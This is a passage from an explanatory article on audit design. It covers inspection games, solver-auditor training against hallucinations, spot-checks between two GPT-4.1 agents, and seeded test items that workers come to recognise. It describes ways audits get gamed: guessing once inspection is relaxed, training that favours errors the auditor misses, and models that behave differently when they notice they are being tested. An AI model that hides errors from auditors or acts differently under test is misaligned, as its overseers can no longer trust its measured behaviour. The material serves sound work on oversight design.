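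With the lower penalty, the contractor's best strategy is to deliver good work until the auditor switches to reduced inspection, and then start guessing. Each bad lot has a 72% chance of bringing back normal inspection, and the contractor then needs at least ten accepted lots to return to reduced inspection. The contractor could guess on about one lot in eight. The auditor can remove this gain by giving a random one in seven lots the full (132, 3) inspection during the reduced period.

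Auditors should be careful about relaxing the audit in two ways at once. If they check only one lot in four and also use the smaller sample, the chance of rejecting a bad lot falls to 6%, and the penalty would have to be almost $8,000.

### What a penalty means for a model

A fine has no obvious meaning for a language model. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a practical definition in which a model has an incentive towards a behaviour if its training makes that behaviour more likely. A penalty is then a training update that makes the behaviour less likely. A model version that no longer receives updates can't be penalised this way. The organisation can withdraw that version after an audit, but the inspection game offers no guarantee that the prospect of withdrawal will change the model's behaviour. The organisation can penalise the vendor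 instead, since the vendor can retrain the model.

A downside described in a model's instructions can also affect what the model does, even though nobody experiences that downside. In Lijo's experiment with financial briefs, the reviewing model skipped most lookups when its instructions implied that checking wasn't worth the time. It is uncertain whether a threatened penalty would affect a model as reliably.

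Agarwal and colleagues apply the inspection game to a *solver*, a model that answers questions, and an *auditor*, a model that decides whether to challenge the answers. In equilibrium, the share of acceptable answers is

(reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm)

The solver's penalty does not affect the equilibrium share of acceptable answers, as with the contractor's penalty earlier. If the auditor gains 1 for each catch and loses 0.1 for each audit and 0.2 for each false alarm, 75% of answers are acceptable. Without the false-alarm penalty, the share is 90%, because the auditor has more reason to challenge answers. This equilibrium is not generally stable, so two models in training may never settle there.

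Their remedy is to keep changing the rewards while both models train. A separate program tries different sets of rewards and favours those that lead to the best combined results. In a small demonstration, a correct answer that the auditor leaves alone scores 1, a wrong answer that the auditor catches scores 0.5, and a wrong answer that the auditor misses scores −1. Declining to answer scores only 0.1, because a solver that never answered would make no errors but would be useless.

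In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, this approach reduced hallucinations on programming tasks by up to 52% compared with the best alternative tested. On a separate programming benchmark, it reduced them by 32% compared with a fixed right-or-wrong reward. These results show that joint training can reduce unfounded answers, but not that it would deter a model from hiding harmful actions.

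In the basic version of this game, training on audit results can favour errors that are hard to detect, because the solver gets the same reward for an unaudited wrong answer as for a right one. Training the auditor at the same time is meant to counter this. An organisation should also keep a second set of audits whose results never enter training, and estimate the error rate from that set alone.

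In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) tested spot-checks between two agents based on GPT-4.1. A Trader proposed transactions and a Risk Manager approved or rejected them. The Trader could attach up to four kinds of checkable claims, for example that the risk was within the limit. The Risk Manager audited some proposals and verified some or all of their claims. If only one claim is false, an audit that verifies one claim in four has a 25% chance of finding it.

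When the Trader could not attach claims, the Risk Manager approved far fewer of the borderline but acceptable proposals. With claims, approvals recovered, and the rate of bad approvals stayed low at every audit rate and with very small audits. Bańka and Chudziak conclude that a few random spot-checks can preserve safety. But since bad approvals were low at every audit rate, the audits may not be the reason. The Risk Manager also had a rule to reject unclear proposals without supporting claims, and GPT-4.1 may have reported truthfully most of the time.

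### Seeded items that workers recognise

The auditor chooses seeded items before the work is done, so a labeler may be able to recognise them. Random re-checks don't have this weakness. If a labeler gets 6% of ordinary items wrong but recognises two-thirds of the seeded ones and answers those correctly, the error rate measured on the seeded items will be only 2%.

Labelers who talk to each other can quickly use up a pool of seeded items. Suppose the pool has 200 items and each of 20 labelers sees a random 50 of them in a month. The chance that none of a labeler's 19 colleagues has seen a given item is 0.75^19, or 0.4%. If the labelers share what they remember, they will know almost the whole pool by the end of the month.

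Feedback makes seeded items easier to recognize. In the field experiment by Epping and colleagues, users were shown the right answer after each seeded image, so they could tell that the image was seeded. The feedback may have improved their work, so an auditor might want to keep it, but should then retire each seeded item after use. Ordinary items that two experts have recently checked are good replacements because they look like the rest of the work.

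The auditor can test whether labelers recognize seeded items by comparing their error rates on old and new ones. If labelers get 4 of 100 old items wrong and 14 of 100 new ones of similar difficulty, they have probably seen the old ones. In that case, only the error rate on the new items is useful.

Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. A sample of test items then measures only how a model behaves during tests, which may differ from how it behaves in ordinary use. The auditor can reduce this problem by sampling at random from ordinary work the model has already finished, since the selection cannot affect how the model did that work.
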